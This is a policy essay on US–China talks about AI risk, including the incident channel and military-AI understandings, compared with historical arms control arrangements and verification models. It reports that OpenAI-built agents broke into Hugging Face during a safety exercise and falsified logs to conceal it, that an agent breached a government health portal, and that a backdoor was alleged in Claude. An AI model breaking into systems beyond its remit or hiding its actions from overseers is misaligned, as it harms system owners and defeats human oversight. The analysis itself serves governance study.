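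Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two countries' leaders had said so together. Neither government was known to be planning to let AI make those decisions, so neither gave up much by agreeing. The statement also still allowed AI to help detect an attack or recommend a response. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on more specific red lines, according to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

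AI Safety China credits the Geneva round with producing the Lima statement. That is plausible, though the two presidents could have agreed on one sentence without it. China had halted its nuclear arms control talks with the United States four months before the statement, so it was willing to make a promise about nuclear weapons while refusing to negotiate over them.

### Two years without a round

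The two governments agreed later in 2024 to hold a second round, but Biden left office before it took place. The dialogue lapsed without either side formally suspending it.

According to Geopolitechs, the Trump administration was lukewarm about the talks after it took office in January 2025, and the two countries' dealings over AI were mostly about chips and computing power. Many people had expected Trump to revive the talks, but the tariff war of 2025 gave officials more urgent subjects to discuss. The first round had also produced nothing, such as a joint project or a list of contacts, that required a second meeting.

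The gap seems less likely to have been caused by export controls than by neither government wanting the talks enough to overcome the other difficulties. China had complained about the controls in Geneva, but it agreed to new talks in 2026 while they were still in place and Washington had not offered to lift them.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

In spring 2026 the American company Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos, from public release because hackers could have exploited it. Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described Mythos as a sudden jump in ability and expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Bessent told CNBC that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a "protocol" to keep such models away from non-state actors (quoted in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI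 governance*).

Mythos explains the American change of mind better than the Chinese one. Chinese experts were asking for talks before Anthropic announced the model. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume. In Munich in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Mythos did strengthen their case. Around the time of the summit, a think tank close to the Chinese state cited it as an example of how quickly the risks were growing. Relations had also improved since the tariff war, so the talks might have restarted in some form without Mythos, though probably with less American interest.

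China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that it was "a little hard" to agree on them with a competitor.

Bessent said that the talks could begin within four to eight weeks. They began about eighteen weeks after the summit.

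### The September agreement

The first session took place the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, during the eighth round of US–China trade consultations, according to Global Times. Bessent led the American side, and He Lifeng, the vice premier responsible for trade talks, led the Chinese side. Bessent focused on creating the incident channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

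When the presidents met on 24 September, Xi called for AI to stay under human control and Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026). They still approved what their officials had prepared. The Chinese foreign ministry said that the two sides would "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the White House described the outcome similarly. The main difference was that the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while Chinese statements continued to say "AI".

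Choosing Bessent and He moved the AI talks from diplomats and security officials to tariff negotiators. This solved the mismatch of 2024, because both men are senior and already know each other. It also made the talks part of the trade relationship, and neither man runs an agency that tests AI models or commands weapons.

### An undefined "incident"

In the days before the Shenzhen summit, Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had said only that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious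 incidents.

Events in 2026 show why the definition matters. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the agents had entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might have suspected the US government. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how Washington could assure Beijing that such a breach was not a deliberate attack.

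The channel could help in such a case only if the company noticed what its agents had done and told its own government. Officials would then have to decide whether the event was serious enough to report, and the other side would have to believe them. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA, the US government broadcaster, that both countries would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would also have to agree on a threshold for passing reports to each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

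The first step, finding out that one's own AI was responsible, can be slow. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI realised on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably carried it out. Until then, officials would have had nothing to report even on a fully staffed hotline, although the other country could have used it to ask about the attack.

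Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to cover accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Accidents are much easier to report, because a government that has used AI in an attack has strong reason to conceal it, and a government that suspects an attack may not believe the answer it gets. A threshold based only on damage would treat accidents and attacks alike.

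### The understanding reached in Shenzhen

When Bessent set out the dialogue's aims at a dinner in New York on 10 November, he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, asked both countries to put cooperation first and manage their disagreements, ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reports.

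Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, the two countries should communicate more to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control at all times (HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it.

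On 20 November Bessent went further, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA found that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention limits on military systems.

Bessent's wording varied. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying later in the interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording would require human involvement even when a drone chooses a single target, while the last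 would allow that drone to act alone once a general had approved the operation.

Even under the broader version, an officer who has ten seconds to approve an AI's recommendation would be involved in the decision but might have no real control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has tried to use AI to decide faster than its opponents, and that commanders under pressure could come to depend on the AI's advice. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

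The Shenzhen understanding is therefore wider than the Lima statement but has much weaker standing. The White House published what the leaders had agreed in Lima, whereas the only public account of the 2026 understanding is one American official's description, which Xi's general words about human control neither confirm nor contradict.

### The November round

Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had set the next round for 27 November, again within the trade consultations. Their teams had been settling the agenda and participants in person and online. This article appears to be the only source for the date.

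The Shenzhen summit could have served as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said that the United States would discuss the subject there. But on 24 November, five days after the presidents met, the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the round as due that month, in a caption to an essay by Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*. At least some Chinese observers evidently did not count the summit as the round. By 4 December there was no clear public sign that officials had met on 27 November. The silence is not good evidence of a breakdown, since they may have met quietly or chosen a later date.

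### What each government wants

Both governments fear that criminals or terrorists will get hold of powerful AI, and both worry about losing control of it. Bessent has said the talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua, raises the same risk of misuse and adds that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for an attack. Beijing has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data, which suggests that its concern is sincere.

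The United States also wants to stay ahead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent argues that American laboratories have to stay ahead for safety reasons, because they are the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

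That argument has some merit, since defenders with better AI can find and repair weaknesses before attackers use them. But China can reason the same way about American models, and it can cite the recent break-ins by OpenAI's agents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai sees a paradox in which each country may make both less secure by seeking safety through a technological advantage.

The American lead may also have made the talks possible. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in that lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If both are right, American willingness to talk depends partly on a lead that China is trying to close.

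Chinese officials and scholars worry that Washington will use safety to hold their country back. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors on 13 November that the two countries should expand their dialogue on AI and oppose the tendency to treat everything as a security matter, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). The day before, China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. Cai writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk-assessment rules that the United States had written alone.

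The fear that safety talks could help Washington contain China has some basis, because anything Chinese officials revealed about their models could help Washington decide what to restrict next. But Washington hardly needs the talks for containment, since it has restricted chip exports without them since 2022. A rule that served Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors would also affect Chinese companies more than American ones. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a trained model, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private.

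China also prefers a wider forum. On 28 September its foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue with Washington but said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Cai argues that poorer countries must have a say too. Favouring a wider forum gives China more potential allies but does not prevent bilateral talks on incidents, which other governments would have little reason to oppose.

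### The disputes of 2026

| Dispute | Timing | Next exchange on AI |
|---|---|---|
| White House accuses Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" theft of US technology, amid claims that they copied American models | Shortly before the May summit | Agreement to start a dialogue |
| Beijing blocks Meta's purchase of a Chinese-founded AI agent tool | Shortly before the May summit | Agreement to start a dialogue |
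| Suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models | June | First session, in September |
| Head of Nvidia resigns over a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent | November | Shenzhen summit |
| New US limits on chips and remote computing | 16 November | Shenzhen summit, three days later |
| Trade truce due to expire in January 2027 | Autumn | Leaders agree on 19 November to maintain it |

None of these disputes is known to have interrupted the talks. The new chip rule was the most direct challenge to them. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting computing power from data centres in other countries, and the rule restricted that. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. So Bessent's department,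 the Treasury, had helped tighten the controls days before he travelled to China to discuss AI risk.

In May Sun Chenghao had suggested leaving chip exports to separate meetings to improve the atmosphere of the AI talks. The governments did not do this, since the same senior officials deal with both subjects. Still, neither side is known to have made the talks depend on chips in 2026. Bessent said after Shenzhen that competition with China would not affect the military understanding. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reported Beijing's protest on 4 December but mentioned no threat to the dialogue.

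The Nvidia affair caused more trouble inside Washington than between the two governments, even though it combined spying, smuggling and the AI industry's most valuable product. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive after admitting to a relationship with a former executive of a Singaporean data centre operator that US officials suspect of diverting restricted chips to China. Trump and Bessent both said that the matter did not come up with the Chinese in Shenzhen. Nvidia later reinstated Huang, who told Congress on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. The affair led to the new chip rule and to a quarrel between the Treasury and the Commerce Department.

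The trade truce probably helped the talks. Both presidents wanted to keep it, and they were also discussing tariff cuts of about $60 billion. The same officials handled AI and trade, so breaking off the AI dialogue would have disrupted their work on trade.

The long wait between May and September is harder to interpret. The suspension of access to Anthropic's models fell within that period and could have contributed to the delay, but so could ordinary preparation for Xi's visit. If the November round also slipped, the chip rule, the Nvidia affair and a crowded diplomatic calendar would all be possible causes.

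All the disputes in the table concern trade or technology. Taiwan caused four of the seven interruptions to earlier US–China contacts, but it did not cause a crisis between the two presidents in 2026. Xi did warn Trump in Shenzhen that mishandling it could set relations back badly, though China described the relationship as "generally stable" in its account of that meeting. The talks have therefore survived several disputes while the leaders were on good terms, but they have not yet been through a crisis in the relationship as a whole.

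## What separated the arrangements that broke from those that lasted

Governments usually kept an arrangement going when they would soon have felt its loss. This comes closest to explaining which arrangements lasted and which broke, though no single feature separates every case. Research on why rivals so seldom agree on limits in the first place points to a different problem, which is that inspectors may learn too much.

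### The cases compared

The table describes each arrangement at the time it broke or, if it lasted, when it was under the most strain. The entries on domestic politics and the cost of stopping are partly matters of judgement.

| Arrangement | Relations | Outside power | Verification | Alleged violation | Linkage | Domestic politics | Run by | Cost of stopping | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
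| London naval treaty, 1936 | Worsening | European navies | Spies, press | None serious | None | Japanese demand for equality | Political leaders | Late | Expiry; Japan left the system |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1970s | Warm | None clear | None | By Moscow, later admitted | None | Soviet scientists and generals wanted money | Military, in secret | Low while hidden | Secret violation |
| Smallpox campaign, 1967–1980 | Mixed | None | Outbreak reports | None | None | Little dispute | World Health Organization | Disease would spread again | Finished its work |
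| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1980–1983 | Hostile | None | Crews' own reports | By Soviet ships | Considered, rejected | Survived changes of president | Navies | Early | Lasted |
| US–Soviet space agreement, 1982 | Hostile | None | Not needed | None | Poland | Reagan wanted to punish Moscow | Space agencies | Low | Lapsed |
| ABM Treaty, 2001 | Warm | North Korea, Iran | Satellites | None current | None | New US president opposed it | Political leaders | Late | US withdrawal |
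| Nuclear security work in Russia, 2012–2014 | Worsening | None | American audits | None | Partly Ukraine | Russian resentment of aid | Laboratories, ministries | Possible theft | Mostly ended |
| Plutonium agreement, 2016 | Hostile | None | Planned | By the US | Sanctions, NATO | US cost-cutting | Political leaders | Low | Suspension, then denunciation |
| Cyber accord, 2015–2018 | Worsening | None | None agreed | By China | US threat of sanctions | New US president | Ministers | Low | Hacking returned; talks lapsed |
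| INF Treaty, 2018–2019 | Poor | China | Inspections until 2001 | By Russia; countercharges | None | US president critical of it | Political leaders | Late | US withdrawal |
| Space station, 2014 and 2022 | Hostile | None | Joint crews | None | Threatened | Moscow replaced its agency's head | Space agencies | Early, severe | Lasted |
| Syria military line, 2017–2022 | Hostile | None | None | None | Threatened | Little dispute | Officers | Early | Lasted |
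| US–China maritime talks, 2022 | Poor | None | Joint reviews | Each complained | Taiwan | Beijing wanted to protest | Officers | Low for Beijing | Suspension, then resumption |
| US–China defence link, 2023 | Poor | None | None | None | Balloon | Chinese officers needed permission | Political leaders | Low | Disuse |
| US–China nuclear talks, 2024 | Mixed | None | None | None | Taiwan | Beijing valued secrecy | Diplomats | Low | Halted |
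| New START, 2023–2026 | Hostile | China | Inspections until 2020 | Each accused the other | Ukraine | New US president in 2025 | Political leaders | Late | Suspension, expiry |

### Testing the explanations

A crisis is neither necessary nor sufficient for an arrangement to break down. The United States left the ABM Treaty when its relations with Russia were warm, and the Soviet Union built up Biopreparat during détente. Six of the arrangements faced openly hostile relations, and half of those lasted. Crises still matter because they make governments look for arrangements to end, and governments tend to choose the ones they will not miss.

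Outside powers help explain why the three nuclear treaties ended, but no third country caused the plutonium agreement to end. Outside powers can also bring rivals together. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits this argument well. When a third country is rising, two rivals have more reason to keep an agreement that restrains it and less reason to keep one that restrains only themselves.

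Thorough inspections did not save INF or New START, while the Incidents at Sea Agreement has lasted without any inspectors. Verification seems to matter mainly where a state could otherwise break the rules in secret. The Soviet Union could do so in Biopreparat's laboratories because nobody outside the country could see into them, whereas both crews know what happened after a near-collision at sea.

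Accusations of cheating helped to end the INF Treaty, but the ABM Treaty outlived the Krasnoyarsk radar by more than a decade. Moscow eventually admitted that the radar was a violation, whereas Russia never admitted that its 9M729 missile broke the INF Treaty. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Washington's long delay in publicly accusing Russia over the 9M729 gives this claim some support, although Washington refused to sign new treaties until the Krasnoyarsk radar was gone. The paper concedes that slowness may prolong an agreement but argues that it can damage American security, and a treaty that survives because one side overlooks cheating is not much of a success in any case.

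Many of the cases that ended badly involved linkage, but this is partly circular, because a government that cites Taiwan or Ukraine when it stops talking has by definition linked the talks to that dispute. In most of these cases, the government that made the link got no concession. The main exception is Krasnoyarsk, where Washington asked for something small on the same subject.

A narrow subject makes an agreement easier to sign and, as with the maritime talks, easier to restart, but it can also make the agreement easier to abandon. The US–China defence link is only a telephone line, and China still declined the American call in 2023. The plutonium agreement broke down even though it covered a single material that neither country needed for weapons. The space station, by contrast, is hard to leave partly because it is so large and complicated.

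New American presidents played a part in the end of all three nuclear treaties, but a new president also saved New START in 2021. Changes of leadership explain even less about Soviet and Russian decisions. Vladimir Putin was president both when Russia extended New START and when it suspended the treaty. Leonid Brezhnev led the Soviet Union both when it signed the ban on biological weapons and when it broke the ban.

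Having professionals run an arrangement helps it last, because they can handle complaints without involving their leaders. But Chinese officers could not keep the maritime talks going in 2022 once Beijing decided to stop them, and in 1980 American scientists themselves suspended their seminars with the Soviet academy.

Mutual dependence kept the space station going, but it protects an arrangement only when both sides depend on the arrangement itself. China and the United States trade goods worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but none of that trade depends on the defence link. As in the US–Russian cases after 2014, the best guide to whether an arrangement will last is what a government would soon lose by stopping it.

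This explanation also has hard cases, including the nuclear security work that Russia ended and the maritime talks that China cut even though a collision had killed a Chinese pilot in 2001. Beijing thought such talks mostly helped the Americans to keep patrolling. The explanation therefore has to depend on how much harm the government itself expects from a break. That makes it harder to disprove, since after any break one can say that the government must have expected little harm. It is most convincing where officials named the harm beforehand, as the legal adviser M. J. Cifrino did in 1980 when he argued against postponing the naval review.

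The table has eight possible causes and only sixteen cases, so several explanations can fit equally well. The cases are also not independent, since eleven involve Washington and Moscow and the conflict over Ukraine affected several of those. They are the famous cases too, so a little-known arrangement that worked, or that officials quietly dropped, is less likely to appear. A wider search would not solve the shortage of cases. Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, compared agreements on non-nuclear forces from the end of the First World War to the present and had only 22 cases.

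Motives are uncertain as well. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) distinguishes three reasons to negotiate: to disarm, to make the military balance more stable and to gain an advantage. It finds all three in the Nixon administration's approach to the ABM Treaty. Later governments may likewise have several reasons for leaving a treaty, and they may not announce the most important one.

### When inspectors learn too much

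The table contains only arrangements that governments agreed on. Most weapons have never been under an agreed limit. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) treats this as a puzzle, because arms are expensive and two rivals could save money by settling directly on the outcome that arming would have produced. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they don't, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. The paper argues that agreements are rare because inspectors see more than the weapons they came to check.

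In their model, state A watches state B, which might arm. In each period, the two divide something they both want, worth 1 in total. B can secretly spend *k* on an attempt to arm, which succeeds with probability λ. A detects a failed attempt with probability τ. A can respond by going to war or by arming too, and both responses involve losses. As in the repeated game described earlier, δ is the weight a state gives to the next period.

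Under a deal, B does not arm and A gives B a larger share in return. B keeps to the deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

Here S is what the two sides save by avoiding both conflict and arming, which is also the most A can offer B as a reward. W is what B could expect after arming successfully, and V is what it could expect if A caught it and ended the deal. The left side is the reward B risks losing by cheating, and the right side is what it hopes to gain.

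In an invented example, δ is 0.99, so everything in dispute, now and in future, is worth 100. Without a deal the two sides would fight, which would leave A with 45 and B with 35 and destroy the other 20. If B had armed first, it would get 75. Each attempt to arm costs B 0.2 and has a 5 per cent chance of success. B then keeps the deal as long as A has at least a 4 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt. If the chance of success were 10 per cent, A would need about a 10 per cent chance of detection.

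If A's satellites and spies are that good, the two sides can make a deal without inspections. If not, B has to let inspectors in, and what they see may help A win a conflict. In the example with a 5 per cent chance of success, A can expect 45 from fighting, and the deal becomes impossible once inspections raise that figure above about 63. A could then attack using what it had learned, while B could expel the inspectors and arm. Together these options would be worth more than the 100 a deal has to share, so no division could satisfy both sides.

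A deal that needs inspections is therefore possible only if the inspections can reveal enough about cheating without revealing too much about everything else. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a side was cheating, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make the inspections as thorough as necessary.

Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at his Special Security Office. That office both hid weapons work and protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

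Between the world wars, the naval powers could limit battleships without inspectors because ships took years to build in open yards. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have exposed its military weakness, which its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

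In the INF talks, the United States realised that its own proposal for unrestricted inspections would expose too much at American plants. The negotiators settled for more limited monitoring, including a sensor at one factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

There is strong archival evidence that governments worried about this trade-off. Coe and Vaynman also note that the arms races in their three periods account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in two centuries. This makes the cases important, but it doesn't show that the trade-off caused that share of arming. They argue that domestic opposition to arms control mostly follows from the same problem, since hawks object to limits that nobody can check. But the Republican senators who wanted to end the ABM Treaty in the 1990s objected to the limits themselves.

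The model also explains why deals are rare better than it explains why they end. Satellites could still verify compliance with the ABM Treaty when the United States withdrew from it. New START fits the model more closely. Inspections of Russian nuclear bases became riskier for Moscow once Washington was arming Ukraine, which is roughly what Putin argued in 2023. But Russia also stopped sending the kinds of data and notifications it had supplied for twelve years, so fear of exposure was probably not its only reason. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, observes that much of the debate concerns how to share proof of compliance safely, and asks why adversaries negotiate in the first place.

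### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why states limit some weapons and not others. They suggest two differences matter. One is how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely armies and industries use the technology, which determines how many other secrets inspectors might see.

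They classified 24 technologies, some of them in more than one period, which gave 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles (2 cases): long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Limits with few or no inspections (16 cases): warships, aircraft, artillery |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Narrow limits, often with close inspection (6 cases): nuclear fuel, chemical weapons | Almost no limits (5 cases): cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970 |

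Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for space flights and weapons. By the early 1970s, military missiles sat in underground silos and space rockets had become larger and visibly different, so the two sides could agree on limits without inspections.

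By contrast, the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons three times between 1978 and 1989 without reaching agreement. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons. By then, both countries' armed forces and many businesses relied on satellites. The Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could expose too much about other American space systems.

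Vaynman and Volpe call this last group a "dead zone" for arms control. The one agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they count as support for their theory because it had no workable verification. That is a reasonable reading of the Soviet case, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since any weak ban in the dead zone would count as support. With only five cases there, other explanations are possible. The first round of anti-satellite talks, for example, took place as détente was collapsing, although the superpowers still signed a missile agreement in June 1979.

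The theory also doesn't cover disputes over two military systems that look alike. The quarrel over the 9M729 was about whether the missile was banned or permitted, and no one thought it was civilian.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. For technologies there, they suggest rules about behaviour instead of limits on what states may own, as in the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The drawback is that a state can respond only after the other side has broken a rule.

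### What happens after a state leaves

Statistical studies cover far more cases, though few of those cases resemble arms treaties between rivals. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* counts more than 4,800 withdrawals from treaties registered between 1919 and 2019. States left security agreements less often than economic, labour or environmental ones. Some of the states that withdrew most often, such as Canada and Sweden, were also among the most committed to international cooperation, so a state that leaves a treaty is not necessarily hostile to treaties in general.

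The legal form of an agreement may also matter. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* uses survival analysis to compare how long American treaties last with how long executive agreements last, which do not need the Senate's advice and consent. Treaties lasted longer, which Nyarko attributes to the political difficulty of getting them through the Senate. Presidents may also choose the treaty form for commitments they already expect to last. The cases here mostly show the opposite pattern. The ABM, INF and New START treaties broke down despite Senate approval, while the Incidents at Sea Agreement has lasted without ever going to the Senate.

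*Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on the consequences of leaving a treaty. It tests whether other states become less willing to cooperate with the country that left. The data cover 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010, including 222 cases in which one state was the first to leave while others stayed. For each case, Schmidt compared the remaining members with similar states outside the treaty, before and after the exit. He measured cooperation by how often a state joined other treaties to which the departing country already belonged.

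Over the seven years after an exit, the remaining members joined 7.9 per cent fewer such treaties than they would have if they had followed the outsiders' trend. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. Outsiders did not change their behaviour, so the departing state does not seem to have gained a general reputation for unreliability. The fall did not begin before the exit, which makes it less likely that worsening relations caused both the exit and the fall. The fall was larger when the exit attracted more attention.

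Counting ratifications gives trivial treaties the same weight as important ones. More seriously for the cases here, only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties. Schmidt also left out two-party treaties because the records often do not show which side ended them, so his data do not include the ABM and INF withdrawals. Russia signed the Moscow Treaty while the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty was still pending, but this hardly contradicts his finding, because an effect of about one treaty in thirteen is too small to see in a single pair of countries.

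Other research suggests that agreements with many members can cope with a departure. In a separate study, Schmidt finds that an exit speeds up reform of that treaty but hinders reform elsewhere. Inken von Borzyskowski and her co-author studied 532 international organisations and found that withdrawals in general do not end an organisation, although the departure of a founding member can hasten its end. Organisations seemed more likely to survive after an economically powerful member left, often because they reformed or the member came back. Public opinion may also help agreements survive. Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow*, reports that an American exit leaves worldwide support for such cooperation largely intact and mainly influences the president's own supporters.

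When one side leaves a treaty between two rivals, the treaty ends, because there is no group of remaining members to reform it or hold a place open for the one that left. The INF Treaty between the United States and Russia ended this way when the United States withdrew in 2019.

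## Whether talks on AI risk can be kept apart from the rivalry

The United States and China can probably keep a line for reporting AI accidents separate from their quarrel over chips. Keeping it in use during a crisis over Taiwan would be much harder. They could hardly separate a limit on AI development from the rivalry, because each side would need to know about the other's chips to verify compliance.

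### Outside powers, verification and dependence

The outside powers in AI are other states, private companies and anyone who uses an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own computers. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Almost all Chinese models are open, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). If both are right, anyone with enough computing power can run a model nearly as good as the best one from the previous year.

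If Washington and Beijing agreed to slow their leading models, outsiders not bound by the agreement would catch up, and the limit would lose value as the nuclear treaties did. But outsiders also give the two countries a reason to cooperate on preventing misuse, because a terrorist group with a capable model threatens both. The spread of nuclear weapons gave the United States and the Soviet Union a similar reason to cooperate in the 1960s.

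Verification is a problem mainly for agreements that limit AI. A very large data centre is hard to hide from satellites, but a satellite cannot show whether the computers inside are training a new model or serving customers. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the American free-market think tank R Street, overstates the difficulty when it argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage and that nobody could tell a compliant research programme from one that broke a treaty. But to tell training from serving customers, inspectors would need to know which chips a company has and what those chips are doing. American officials already want this information about China to trace smuggled chips and tighten export controls, so China would have good reason to fear that inspectors would learn too much.

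An incident channel avoids this difficulty because it places no limits on either side. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the planned channel and dialogue would neither restrain innovation nor change the balance of power. Either government could therefore easily agree to them, but could also easily abandon them.

The two countries depend a little on each other's AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face. But anyone could download that model without asking Beijing, so suspending the talks would not have cut off access to it. The space station's crew, by contrast, needed Russian engines and people to operate them. So far the AI talks have given neither government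 anything it would miss within days or weeks, and earlier arrangements that lacked such a benefit were the easiest to stop.

A steady exchange of warnings about software flaws might change this, because hospitals, banks and power companies in both countries run much of the same open-source software. But the exchange would be awkward, since intelligence agencies can use an unrepaired flaw for spying. Warnings can also turn into accusations. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that the Chinese company Alibaba then banned internal use of Claude.

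### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A country with enough warheads to retaliate loses little by not building more. But AI is a general-purpose technology, so a country that stopped improving it might give up economic growth and medical research as well as military power. Governments also knew by the 1960s what a nuclear weapon could do, whereas they still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

Several proposals that Hatz reviews treat advanced chips like bomb material, as an input that governments can count and control. The comparison is useful, but the politics are different. The United States and the Soviet Union could both make bomb material, and they worked together to keep it from other countries. Washington uses its chip controls against China, the country it would need as a partner, so the two countries are fighting over the input that is easiest to count.

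Despite these differences, one nuclear precedent applies fairly well. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. One study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China would have the same objection to a freeze on AI at today's levels, since it would leave American companies ahead.

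### How an AI agent differs from a warship

After a collision at sea, both crews know roughly what happened and whose ships were involved, and each navy can order its captains to behave differently. An AI agent, by contrast, may come from a company in one country, work for a customer in another and run on servers in a third. It may still be active when officials first hear about it, and they do not directly command the engineers who can stop it.

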